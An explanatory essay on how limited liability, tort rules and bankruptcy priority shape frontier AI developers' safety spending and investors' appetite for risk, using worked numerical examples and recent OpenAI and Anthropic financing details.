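# Limited liability and asymmetric payoffs for frontier AI developers and investors

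## What is limited liability, and who bears the losses it leaves uncovered?

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. Nearly every large company operates under it, including frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rule matters when a company owes more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $200 billion of assets, no loans and no insurance, and the courts hold it liable for $1 trillion of harm caused by one of its models. Its victims collect at most 20 cents for each dollar of harm, and somewhat less after legal and administrative fees. The shareholders lose their shares but owe nothing more, even if they could cover the shortfall several times over. The remaining $800 billion is the uncovered loss, meaning the part of a harm that exceeds what the liable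 company and its insurers can pay.

Under limited liability, the people who put money into a company can lose only what they put in. The company itself, in this case the AI developer, is still liable in full, even if paying takes everything it has. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, the standard economic defense of the rule, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain that someone who pays $100 for stock risks that $100, as does someone who buys a $100 bond or sells the company $100 of goods on credit. "No one risks more than he invests," they write. Managers and other employees do not owe the company's debts just because they work there. In rare cases, courts set the rule aside and make shareholders pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

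### When the company owes anything at all

Tort law determines whether the hypothetical developer owes the $1 trillion. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American tort law by default requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. An AI developer owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who are not its customers.

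A company that breaches its duty of care and causes harm is liable for negligence. Suppose researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm to test whether it can. If the worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages property on millions of machines, the company may be liable for its careless containment. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and they are slow to add new ones.

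Under a pure negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care and still caused a $1 trillion disaster would owe nothing. The victims would bear the whole loss, but not because of limited liability, which affects only losses that the company legally owes and cannot pay.

### The order of payment

When a company that cannot pay its debts goes into bankruptcy, the law ranks the people it owes. In the basic order, secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular assets as a mortgage lender does on a house, come first, unsecured creditors come next, and shareholders get whatever remains, if anything (Lubben, 2016, *The Overstated Absolute Priority Rule*). Most countries treat tort claims, including those of accident victims, as ordinary unsecured claims, but Spain is an exception and gives tort victims some priority (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026, *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*).

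Borrowing therefore cuts what victims can collect. Suppose the hypothetical developer still has $200 billion of assets, but financed $50 billion with loans secured on its data centers and another $50 billion with ordinary bonds. The secured lenders take their $50 billion first. That leaves $150 billion for $1,050 billion of unsecured claims, so victims and bondholders alike get about 14 cents on the dollar. If the developer had instead borrowed $150 billion, all of it secured, the victims would get 5 cents on the dollar.

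Giving victims higher priority among creditors has a limited effect when the harm is this large. In the version with $50 billion of each kind of debt, putting victims ahead of the bondholders raises their recovery from about 14 cents on the dollar to 15. Putting them ahead of the secured lenders as well brings it back to 20. No ranking can raise it further, because the company has nothing else to distribute.

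A bankrupt company does not always close. The *Investor Bulletin* (2015) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that a failed company in the United States may go through Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells the assets and pays what debts the money will cover, or Chapter 11, in which the company restructures its debts and keeps operating. Either way, the old shares usually end up worthless. The SEC warns that after a reorganization, creditors normally receive the new shares. If an AI developer's models and staff were still worth something after a disaster, the people it had injured could in principle, as creditors, end up owning a large part of the company, and their compensation would then depend on its future profits.

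### Lenders can charge for the risk and victims cannot

Bondholders and accident victims may both be creditors in a bankruptcy, but only the bondholders chose to deal with the company and could set terms. If a safe government bond pays 4 percent and a lender thinks the developer has a 2 percent chance of failing within the year and repaying nothing, the lender will ask for a little over 6 percent. The lender can also insist on collateral, or on promises that the company will not take certain risks while the loan is outstanding. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that limited liability imposes no uncompensated risk on such voluntary creditors, because the company pays them in advance for the chance of default. They also count employees, suppliers and consumers as voluntary creditors.

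An involuntary creditor is someone a company owes money to who never agreed to deal with it, such as an accident victim. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, an influential 1991 attack on limited liability, Hansmann and Kraakman point out that tort victims cannot check a company's finances before it injures them, or demand payment for the risk that it will be unable to compensate them. The shareholders therefore decide on their own how much property will be available to pay for the injuries the company causes.

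The distinction between voluntary and involuntary creditors is not always clear. A customer hurt by a product had a contract with the seller, yet courts often treat the injury as a tort. Hansmann and Kraakman's test is whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the danger beforehand and declined to deal. A business that knowingly accepts the risk of an AI agent corrupting its files therefore looks like a voluntary creditor. A patient whose hospital goes offline because of a worm built with the same model looks like an involuntary one, as presumably would most victims of a disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer.

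When a developer pledges its data centers to a bank, the loan gets cheaper partly because the bank would be repaid from them before anyone the developer later injures. In a well-known critique of secured credit, which Casey and Gurrea-Martinez review, Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that collateral can shift value to the borrower and the lender from creditors who cannot adjust their terms. Defenders of secured credit reply that it brings in new money and so makes bankruptcy less likely, which helps everyone the company owes, including future victims. Some add that insurance requirements, or even unlimited shareholder liability for torts, would address the problem more directly than changing the order in which creditors are paid. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured lenders first by default, but would consider giving tort victims priority where insurance and other protections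 fall short.

### Why the law protects shareholders

One argument for limited liability is that shareholders don't need to care who a company's other owners are. Easterbrook and Fischel observe that if every shareholder were liable for all of the company's debts, each would have to monitor the others' wealth, because the richer the others were, the less likely creditors would be to pursue that shareholder's personal assets. Shareholders would also want to stop a wealthy co-owner from selling to a poor one.

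Without limited liability, shares would also be hard to trade. A share that exposes its holder's whole fortune is worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so there could be no single market price. Takeovers would be especially difficult, because the buyer is usually much wealthier than the sellers. Easterbrook and Fischel regard the threat of a takeover as one of the main things that keep managers efficient.

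Limited liability also makes it safer for investors to diversify, which means spreading their money over many companies so that no single failure hurts much. With unlimited liability, diversifying would increase the danger, since any one of fifty companies could ruin the investor. People would hold shares in only a few companies and watch them closely, and companies would pay more for capital. Managers would also turn down ventures that were worthwhile on average but might fail badly, because their shareholders could not afford the losses. Easterbrook and Fischel think this would make society worse off, and anyone who wants investors to fund risky new technology has reason to agree.

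These arguments are strong for loans. A lender that wants more protection than the rule gives can bargain for it, and banks that lend to small family companies often do require the owners' personal guarantees. Easterbrook and Fischel rely heavily on the fact that large companies could offer similar guarantees by contract but hardly ever do, which suggests that both sides prefer limited liability. But accident victims had no chance to negotiate, so the absence of such contracts is not evidence of what they would have accepted.

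Easterbrook and Fischel concede that shifting costs to involuntary creditors is "a real cost of limited liability" but argue that insurance keeps it small. Managers cannot spread their careers over many employers, so they want the company to survive, and the company may therefore buy insurance for more than its own capital. The insurer then charges for risk, as a lender would. This argument is plausible for a trucking firm but much less so for a $1 trillion accident. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves say that policies exclude very large losses and that insurers may refuse risks likely to strike many clients at once.

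Hansmann and Kraakman dispute the other half of the argument, that unlimited liability would damage stock markets. They argue that much of this damage comes from making each shareholder liable for the whole debt. If each owed only a share of the shortfall in proportion to their holding, investors wouldn't need to know how rich the other owners were, and diversification would still work. They concede that large stakes in hazardous companies would become less attractive.

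Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholders' lack of control over managers does not justify shielding them from tort damages. Consider a company with $2 billion of net assets that causes $3 billion of damage. If lack of control excuses the shareholders from the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, which comes out of the value of their shares. Yet hardly anyone thinks large public companies should pay no damages. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contract debts. For torts, they argue that its defenders now carry the burden of proof, but they grant that the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish.

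Limited liability is younger than the joint-stock company, as Hansmann and Kraakman recount. By 1844 England had almost 1,000 joint-stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders, and each shareholder was liable for all the company's debts. Many of these companies wrote limits on liability into their contracts, which bound lenders but presumably not accident victims. From 1844 such companies could incorporate, and from 1855 they could do so with limited liability. In the United States, Massachusetts adopted limited liability in 1830 and Rhode Island in 1849, and neither fell conspicuously behind the neighbors that had adopted it earlier. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and in most states bank shareholders faced double liability, an extra payment on top of the lost investment, until the 1930s. Tort claims against shareholders were apparently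 rare in those years, so this history is stronger evidence that share markets can function without limited liability than that companies behave more safely without it.

### Judgment-proof companies

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it is liable for. This depends on its wealth relative to the harm, so even a very rich company can be judgment-proof. The invented developer could pay in full for a $50 billion accident but not for a $1 trillion one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which set out the economics, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. That person would lose no more than if the liability were $30,000, which weakens the financial reason to take care.

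Discussions of AI risk easily confuse being judgment-proof with having limited liability. Suppose one person owns all of the invented developer and has another $300 billion. Without limited liability, the victims could claim that money too, and would collect $500 billion instead of $200 billion. They would still be $500 billion short. Limited liability therefore accounts for $300 billion of the original $800 billion shortfall, and the rest exists because the harm exceeds everything the responsible parties own. With many shareholders, there would be more wealth to claim, and limited liability would account for a larger share of the shortfall. The victims bear the uncovered loss, except for whatever their own insurance or taxpayer-funded government compensation covers.

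Human extinction is the extreme case of an uncovered loss. Nobody would be left to sue, so a developer's expected payment for causing it is zero under any liability rule. Liability can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, if precautions against lesser catastrophes also guard against extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that they do, because the two risks are correlated.

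## How does limited liability change what a developer spends on safety?

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has a weaker financial reason to prevent it. Shavell's 1986 model, the starting point for most later work, makes this precise. A firm chooses an amount x to spend on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm spends more, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm H, which exceeds the firm's assets, A.

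Society bears both the cost of the care and the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)H

Under strict liability the firm owes H after any accident it causes, but it can pay only A. It therefore chooses the level of care that minimizes

x + p(x)A

Once the potential harm exceeds a firm's assets, any further increase in the harm doesn't change how much the firm spends on safety. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility can lose at most $100 million in a meltdown, so it will spend only as much on safety as a $100 million accident justifies.

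### A worked example

Suppose a new AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster if its developer spends nothing on safety, and each billion dollars spent on safety removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The probability of disaster is then p(x) = 1% × e^(−x), where x is safety spending in billions of dollars. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real relationship between safety spending and risk.

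With no care, the expected harm is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and the first dollar of care prevents about $10 of it. Later dollars prevent less, and society should stop when another dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm, which happens when 10 × e^(−x) = 1. That gives x = ln 10, or about $2.3 billion spent on care, and leaves a 0.1 percent chance of disaster.

A developer with $200 billion of assets makes the same calculation but has less to lose. Its first dollar of care reduces its expected loss by $2 rather than $10, so it stops spending when 2 × e^(−x) = 1. It spends ln 2, or about $0.69 billion, which leaves a 0.5 percent chance of disaster. Compared with the best outcome, it spends $1.6 billion less on care and adds $4 billion to the expected harm. A developer with $100 billion or less spends nothing, because even its first dollar of care would save it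 no more than a dollar.

With H and A in billions, society wants ln(0.01H) and the developer spends ln(0.01A). The shortfall is the difference between them:

ln(H/A)

The $200 billion developer underspends by ln 5, or $1.6 billion, which leaves the remaining risk at H/A times what it should be, here five times. If the possible harm were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the best level of spending would double to $4.6 billion, but the developer would still spend $0.69 billion.

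Some of these results depend on the invented curve, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size. If the risk without any care were 10 percent, the ideal spending on care would be $4.6 billion and the developer would spend $3 billion. The shortfall would still be $1.6 billion, but the developer would be spending 65 percent of the ideal amount instead of 30 percent. If the risk followed p(x) = 1%/(1 + x), the $200 billion developer would leave 2.2 times the ideal risk instead of five times.

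The least reliable prediction is that a $100 billion developer spends nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, assumes instead that the first dollar of care is extremely effective at reducing risk, so every firm with any assets takes some care. This assumption seems more realistic because some precautions cost almost nothing.

Limited liability causes only part of the shortfall in safety spending. Suppose again that one person owns the whole $200 billion developer and has another $300 billion. Without limited liability, the owner could lose all $500 billion and would want the company to spend ln 5, or $1.61 billion, leaving a 0.2 percent risk. Limited liability therefore lowers spending from $1.61 billion to $0.69 billion and raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. The remaining shortfall, also $0.69 billion, would exist even without limited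 liability because the harm is larger than the owner's total wealth. With thousands of shareholders, the effect of limited liability would also depend on whether the people who would otherwise have to pay can influence the safety budget.

### When the developer owes damages only for carelessness

Suppose the developer is liable only for negligence, and courts set the standard of due care at the best level, $2.3 billion. A developer that meets the standard spends $2.3 billion on safety and is not liable. If it ignores the standard, its best option is to spend what it would have spent under strict liability and risk losing everything.

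If the $200 billion developer ignores the standard, it spends $0.69 billion on care and has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $200 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The total of $1.69 billion is less than the $2.3 billion cost of meeting the standard, so the developer is deliberately negligent. A developer with $400 billion that ignored the standard would spend $1.39 billion on care and face $1 billion of expected liability. The total of $2.39 billion is more than the cost of meeting the standard, so this developer complies.

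The break-even point is about $368 billion in assets (H/e), or $250 billion with the alternative curve, 1%/(1 + x). Shavell proves that the break-even point is always below H, so negligence induces full care from some firms that would have taken too little under strict liability. This happens because a firm that falls slightly short of the negligence standard becomes liable for the entire harm, while no single dollar of care makes that much difference under strict liability.

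| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Remaining risk | Care under negligence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or less | nothing | 1% | nothing | 1% |
| $200 billion | $0.69 billion | 0.5% | $0.69 billion | 0.5% |
| $350 billion | $1.25 billion | 0.29% | $1.25 billion | 0.29% |
| $400 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.25% | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |
| $700 billion | $1.95 billion | 0.14% | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |
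| $1 trillion or more | $2.3 billion | 0.1% | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |

Under strict liability, every developer with less than $1 trillion in assets takes too little care, and the shortfall grows gradually as assets fall. Under negligence, developers with at least $368 billion take the right amount of care, but care drops sharply below that level. A developer whose assets fell just below it would cut its safety spending by a billion dollars and nearly triple the risk.

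Limited liability can make more difference under negligence. Without it, the owner with $300 billion outside the company would have $500 billion at stake, which is above the break-even point, so the company's safety spending would rise from $0.69 billion to $2.3 billion.

Courts will not know the best level of care, least of all for a technology this new. In *Insolvency and Biased Standards* (2009), Stremitzer and Tabbach examine the effects of setting the wrong standard. After a disaster, almost any precaution looks obviously necessary, so judges may demand too much. If the standard in the example were $2.8 billion instead of $2.3 billion, the break-even point would rise from $368 billion to about $605 billion. Developers above the new break-even point would spend more than they should, and those between the old and new points would stop complying and spend less than they should.

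A lower standard can therefore produce more safety. The $200 billion developer ignores a standard of $2.3 billion but would meet any standard up to $1.69 billion, because ignoring the standard costs it that much. A standard just under $1.69 billion would cut the risk from 0.5 percent to 0.18 percent. Juan-José Ganuza and Fernando Gómez reached the same conclusion in general terms, that the best standard may be lower for firms that cannot pay in full than for firms that can. This would be awkward in practice, since a court would have to let a company be less careful because it is poorer.

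A more serious problem with the case for negligence is that a negligent defendant can argue that the accident would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer with $500 billion spends $1.61 billion on care and runs a 0.2 percent risk of disaster. Due care would have reduced the risk to 0.1 percent, so half of the disasters it might cause would have happened anyway. If courts could identify those disasters and excuse the developer from paying for them, it would spend $1.61 billion on care and face a 0.1 percent chance of losing $500 billion, for an expected cost of $2.11 billion. Compliance costs $2.3 billion, so the developer would not comply.

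Stremitzer and Tabbach prove that under this version of the rule, negligence produces the same level of care as strict liability at every level of assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) get the same result for accidents of this kind in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. The advantage of negligence therefore depends on making careless firms pay even for harm that care would not have prevented.

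According to Stremitzer and Tabbach, courts often do this when nobody can tell what would have happened without the negligence. After an AI disaster, it may well be impossible to tell. But a court could instead ask whether the negligence more likely than not caused the harm. A developer that kept its risk at or just below 0.2 percent could then escape liability, since at least half of its disasters would have happened anyway. Stremitzer and Tabbach favor a compromise called proportional liability, in which a negligent firm always pays, but only for the share of the harm that its negligence probably caused. If courts set the standard correctly, this induces as much care as making the firm pay for all the harm.

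### Care that costs money the victims would have received

Shavell's original model treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which does not use up the money available to victims. AI developers mostly pay for care in salaries and computing power. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that Shavell's result changes when care costs money, and that a firm facing possible bankruptcy may then take too little care or too much.

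Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the argument. If a firm spends a dollar on care and no accident happens, it is a dollar poorer. If an accident bankrupts the firm, it would have lost that dollar anyway. The dollar therefore costs the firm only 1 − p dollars on average, where p is the chance of the accident. In effect, the victims pay the other p dollars, because they can't collect money the firm has already spent on care.

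If an accident had a 50 percent chance of happening, care would be half price, and a firm might well buy too much of it. At a risk of 0.5 percent, a dollar of care costs 99.5 cents. If the $200 billion developer minimizes x + p(x)(A − x) instead of x + p(x)A, its safety spending rises by about $1.5 million, on a budget of $693 million. A developer with $500 billion spends about $1.2 million less, because money already spent on care is no longer at risk, which leaves slightly less to protect. In the example, only a developer with between about $1,001 billion and $1,002 billion spends too much on care, and the excess is at most about $1 million.

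Shavell notes that the effect matters less when harm is less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies this point to frontier AI and concludes that the discount would not offset the problem for catastrophic tail risks. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, since the discount would be noticeable only for a developer that still expected, say, a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster after taking precautions.

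### Preventing a disaster and shrinking one

The discussion so far has covered only care that makes a disaster less likely, but other precautions reduce the harm if one happens. A ship's navigation equipment helps it avoid a wreck, and its lifeboats reduce the number of deaths if it sinks anyway. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) uses this example to show that a firm's lack of assets distorts the two kinds of spending differently. For an AI developer, testing a model for dangerous behavior before release would mainly help avoid a disaster, while an emergency system that can shut down every running copy would mainly limit the damage.

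Suppose the emergency system costs $100 million and would halve the harm of a disaster, from $1 trillion to $500 billion. With a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, it prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, 25 times its cost. But it is worth nothing to the $200 billion developer, which would lose $200 billion in a disaster with or without it.

The developer would buy the system only if it brought the harm down to $180 billion or less. It would then keep at least $20 billion after a disaster, and a 0.5 percent chance of keeping $20 billion is worth $100 million, the price of the system. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that, in general, when care affects only the size of the harm, a firm either takes the best level of care and stays solvent or takes no care. Beard's discount does not change this, because it takes only half a percent off the price, and a system that still leaves the developer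 insolvent after a disaster is worth nothing to it.

Without limited liability, the owner with another $300 billion would have $500 billion at stake. That owner would still gain nothing from this system, because a $500 billion disaster would take everything, just as a $1 trillion disaster would. A somewhat better system that reduced the harm to $400 billion would be worth buying for that owner, but not for the company alone.

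When a firm can buy prevention and containment separately, it may spend too much on one and neglect the other. Suppose the developer can spend $500 million on containment that limits the harm from any disaster to $150 billion. It can also spend on prevention, with the same returns as before. The best plan for society is to buy the containment and spend another $410 million on prevention. That leaves a 0.67 percent chance of a $150 billion disaster, an expected harm of $1 billion.

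Under strict liability this plan would cost the developer $1.91 billion, including expected damages, which it could pay in full. It can lower its expected cost to $1.69 billion by skipping containment, spending $0.69 billion on prevention, and accepting a 0.5 percent chance of losing its $200 billion. The developer then spends nearly $300 million more on prevention than it should, and the public faces an expected harm of $5 billion instead of $1 billion.

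Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest work out the logic in a follow-up, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), and call this a substitution effect. As in this example, it can arise even for a firm that would have been solvent if it had taken the right precautions. A large total safety budget or testing team is therefore weak evidence that limited assets are not distorting a developer's choices. The amount it spends on limiting the damage from disasters that would bankrupt it anyway would be more informative.

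Many precautions can reduce both the likelihood and the severity of an accident. For example, releasing a model to a few thousand users before a few hundred million makes a disaster less likely and probably smaller. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest compare this kind of care to a motorist's speed, which affects both the chance of hitting a pedestrian and the severity of the injury. In such cases, firms with too few assets to cover the harm still take some care to make an accident less likely, but they ignore the benefit of making it smaller.

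Negligence works better than strict liability here too. If courts required both the containment and the $0.41 billion of prevention, and made a careless developer pay for as much of the harm as it could, compliance would cost $0.91 billion. Ignoring the standard would cost the $200 billion developer $1.69 billion, so it would comply. Under strict liability, the same developer buys no containment. But a court would have to recognize that containment was part of reasonable care and determine how much was reasonable.

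### What the model assumes

These calculations assume that the developer knows the true probability of disaster and that courts always hold it liable when they should. Neither assumption is realistic. If the developer expected to escape liability half the time, perhaps because victims could not prove which company's model had harmed them, its expected loss from a disaster would fall from $200 billion to $100 billion, and in the worked example it would spend nothing on safety. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this chance of escape generally lowers care further when a firm already has too few assets to cover the harm, although it can correct the excessive care that Beard identified.

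A developer that might escape liability can have more reason to limit the harm from a disaster than one that lacks the assets to pay for it. Suppose a developer has more than $1 trillion and courts would hold it liable one time in five. It would expect to pay $200 billion for a $1 trillion disaster, the same as a developer with $200 billion that courts always hold liable. If the disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, a system that halved the harm would save the richer developer $500 million in expected payments. It would save the poorer developer nothing, because the remaining $500 billion of harm would still exceed its assets.

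Misjudging the risk can matter as much as lacking assets. If a developer believed its risk without precautions was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would spend nothing in the example even if it could pay the full $1 trillion. The $200 billion developer would spend the right amount if it overestimated the risk fivefold. A developer's spending depends on the product of its assets, its chance of being liable and its own estimate of the risk, so an overestimate of one can cancel a shortfall in another. But a company building a technology it believes in seems at least as likely to underestimate the danger, so nobody should count on the errors cancelling.

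The developer also cares only about its average loss, so it treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than a certain loss of the same average amount. A more cautious developer would presumably take more care. The developer's assets are also fixed, so it cannot move money out of victims' reach, and rules such as minimum assets or compulsory insurance cannot raise the amount at stake.

The basic model counts only present money, so it leaves out the future profits that a disaster would destroy and the pressure to keep up with rivals. It also leaves out customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other businesses, which also invest in safety. In that model, making the provider liable can raise or lower safety investment, depending on how accident costs behave. In one case, liability changes neither safety nor anyone's profits, because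 the provider charges its customers more for access.

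## Why can a risky AI project be worth more to investors than to society?

A developer decides which projects to pursue and how much to spend on making them safe. It might release a powerful new model this year, or test it for another year and lose customers to rivals. Because their losses are limited, shareholders may prefer the earlier release even when its expected harm exceeds its expected profit.

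### A share as a call option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, with no obligation to do so. Suppose someone holds an option to buy a house for $500,000. If the house is worth $700,000, they buy it and gain $200,000. If it is worth $300,000, they don't buy it and lose only what they paid for the option.

In 1974 the economist Robert Merton valued company shares in the same way. Let V be the value of a company's assets when its debt, D, falls due. If V is larger than D, the shareholders pay the debt and keep the difference. If V is smaller, they walk away and the creditors take the assets. The shareholders therefore receive

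max(V − D, 0)

The technical guide *The Merton 1974 model* explains that this is the payoff of a call option on the company's assets, with D as the purchase price. In the interview *Model Mind* (2025), Merton calls the two "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure.

An option is worth more when the price of the underlying asset is more volatile, because its holder benefits from rises in the price and can ignore falls. Suppose a company has $200 billion of assets and $150 billion of debt due in a year, and the interest rate is zero. If the assets' value has an annual volatility of 20 percent, Merton's formula gives a value of about $51 billion for the shares. At 60 percent, it gives about $71 billion. The assets are still worth $200 billion, so the shareholders' extra $20 billion comes from the lenders, who are now less likely to be repaid in full.

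A large damages claim plays the part of D. If a developer with $200 billion and no loans owes $1 trillion after a disaster, its shareholders receive max(200 − 1,000, 0), which is nothing. The same payoff can be split into two parts:

max(V − D, 0) = (V − D) + max(D − V, 0)

The first part is what the owners would get if they had to pay every claim in full. The second is the uncovered loss.

A company owes its lenders whether or not its project succeeds, but it owes damages only if something goes wrong. A developer's shares can therefore resemble options even if it has no debt. Merton's formula assumes that the value of the assets moves smoothly, which is a poor fit for an AI disaster, so the option payoff applies here better than the formula for pricing it.

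### Risk shifting

Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) how borrowing tempts owners to take bigger risks. Suppose a company owes $150 billion, and a safe project would leave it with $200 billion. The lenders would get $150 billion and the shareholders $50 billion. A risky project has an even chance of leaving the company with $300 billion or $60 billion, an average of $180 billion. That is $20 billion less than the safe project, but the shareholders would get $150 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $75 billion. They would therefore prefer the risky project, although it would reduce the lenders' average repayment to $105 billion.

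Economists call it risk shifting when owners choose a riskier project because others bear part of its losses. Jensen and Meckling argued that lenders anticipate this and set their terms accordingly, which gives owners a reason to accept limits on their risk-taking before they borrow. Accident victims don't set terms, so owners don't have the same reason to limit the risks they impose on victims.

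### A gamble worth $1.89 trillion to the owners

Suppose a developer with $200 billion of assets and no debt can build a model that has a 95 percent chance of adding $2 trillion to the company's value and a 5 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. After a disaster, the courts hold the developer liable for everything and its victims take all it has. The owners' expected gain, in trillions of dollars, is

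0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.89

Counting all of the harm, the expected total is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6

The $2.49 trillion difference is the expected uncovered loss, a 5 percent chance that victims go without $49.8 trillion.

All of these inputs are invented, and the chance and size of the disaster matter most. With the other inputs fixed, the total is negative whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 3.8 percent, but the owners would accept a chance of up to 91 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the total is positive if the harm is below $38 trillion, and the project is then worthwhile for both the owners and society.

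The owners' stake makes little difference. If a disaster would wipe out shares already worth $1.5 trillion, the expected gain would fall only to about $1.8 trillion. The owners would refuse the gamble only if they stood to lose more than $38 trillion. Abolishing limited liability would therefore not stop this project unless the shareholders together had that much wealth.

The total also leaves out whatever the public gains from success, such as better medicine or cheaper software. If those benefits exceed about $0.63 trillion, the project is worth doing after all. That threshold is less than a third of the company's own $2 trillion gain, and many inventions have given their users far more than they gave their inventors. OpenAI (2019), the developer of ChatGPT, said success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, though it said this while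 first seeking outside investors. Some of the $2 trillion might also come at the expense of rival companies, and that part would be no gain to society.

Public benefits create a problem for full liability too. Suppose success would give the public $1 trillion. The project would then have a net value to society of $0.35 trillion, but owners who had to pay for all the harm would still expect to lose $0.6 trillion and so turn it down. Limited liability would lead to the better decision here, because owners would avoid paying for most of the harm, which happens to offset the fact that they don't collect most of the benefit.

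This defense is weaker when the choice is between two versions of the same project. Suppose another year of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 0.1 percent but reduce the prize from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

| | Faster plan | Slower plan |
|---|---|---|
| Value added by success | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Chance of disaster | 5% | 0.1% |
| Owners' expected gain | $1.89 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
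| Expected uncovered loss | $2.49 trillion | $0.05 trillion |
| Total | −$0.60 trillion | $1.45 trillion |

The owners choose the faster plan and gain an extra $0.39 trillion, while the total falls by about $2.05 trillion. If success would benefit the public equally under either plan, those benefits strengthen the case for the slower plan because it is more likely to succeed. The faster plan could still be better if a year's delay would greatly harm the public, for instance by holding back a medicine that would save lives.

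### Who holds the upside

Managers whose careers are tied to one company may want less risk than its shareholders do. Frontier AI developers narrow this gap by giving shares to many of the people they depend on.

Venture capital funds have the clearest appetite for risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that they invest broadly and hope for one or two enormous successes, so they have reason to encourage risky strategies. A fund that puts $100 million into each of twenty companies can lose only $100 million on any one of them, but an investment that grows a hundredfold returns $10 billion.

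Employees with shares also gain from growth, and a developer cannot easily replace them. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, which had no shareholders to answer to, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and Altman was back within days. The firing had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. The sale went ahead a few months later at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

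*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that employees and suppliers with large stakes threaten a developer's public mission more than ordinary shareholders do, because they can cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls its account of the OpenAI crisis speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman more than the board, so the episode is stronger evidence that they had power over the company than that they used it to protect their stakes.

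Founders can have very large stakes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated that each of the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares before the sale, or 1.4 percent of the company after counting shares that others could still acquire. At the offering price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion. The shares closed just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

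Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and also supply its computing power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent when trading began. Together they had invested roughly $51 billion for shares worth about $308 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121 billion with Google over the coming years, whether or not it uses what it pays for. Both take a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services, so they can profit from Anthropic's growth even if its share price doesn't rise further.

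Some of Anthropic's financing rewards growth directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on documents filed with the offering, that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Anthropic prospered, Amazon could convert them and raise its stake to as much as 23.6 percent. If Anthropic failed before Amazon had converted all the notes, Amazon would be a creditor for the rest, and it would compete with disaster victims for Anthropic's remaining assets unless the notes rank below other debts.

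The shares that Amazon and Google hold carry no votes, except where the law requires them. But a supplier can have influence without votes. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

### Owners who would also be victims

Many shareholders would also lose money on their other investments in a disaster. Pension savers and index fund investors own small stakes in hundreds of companies, and a catastrophe that did $50 trillion of harm would damage many of those companies. These investors have a financial reason to care about harm that the developer will never pay for.

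Suppose the same group of investors owned the whole stock market, including the developer. They would reject the faster plan outright only if a disaster would cost their other companies more than about $38 trillion, three-quarters of the total harm. But they would prefer the slower plan if a disaster would cost those companies more than $8 trillion. In this example, diversified ownership gives investors a much stronger reason to slow a profitable project than to abandon it.

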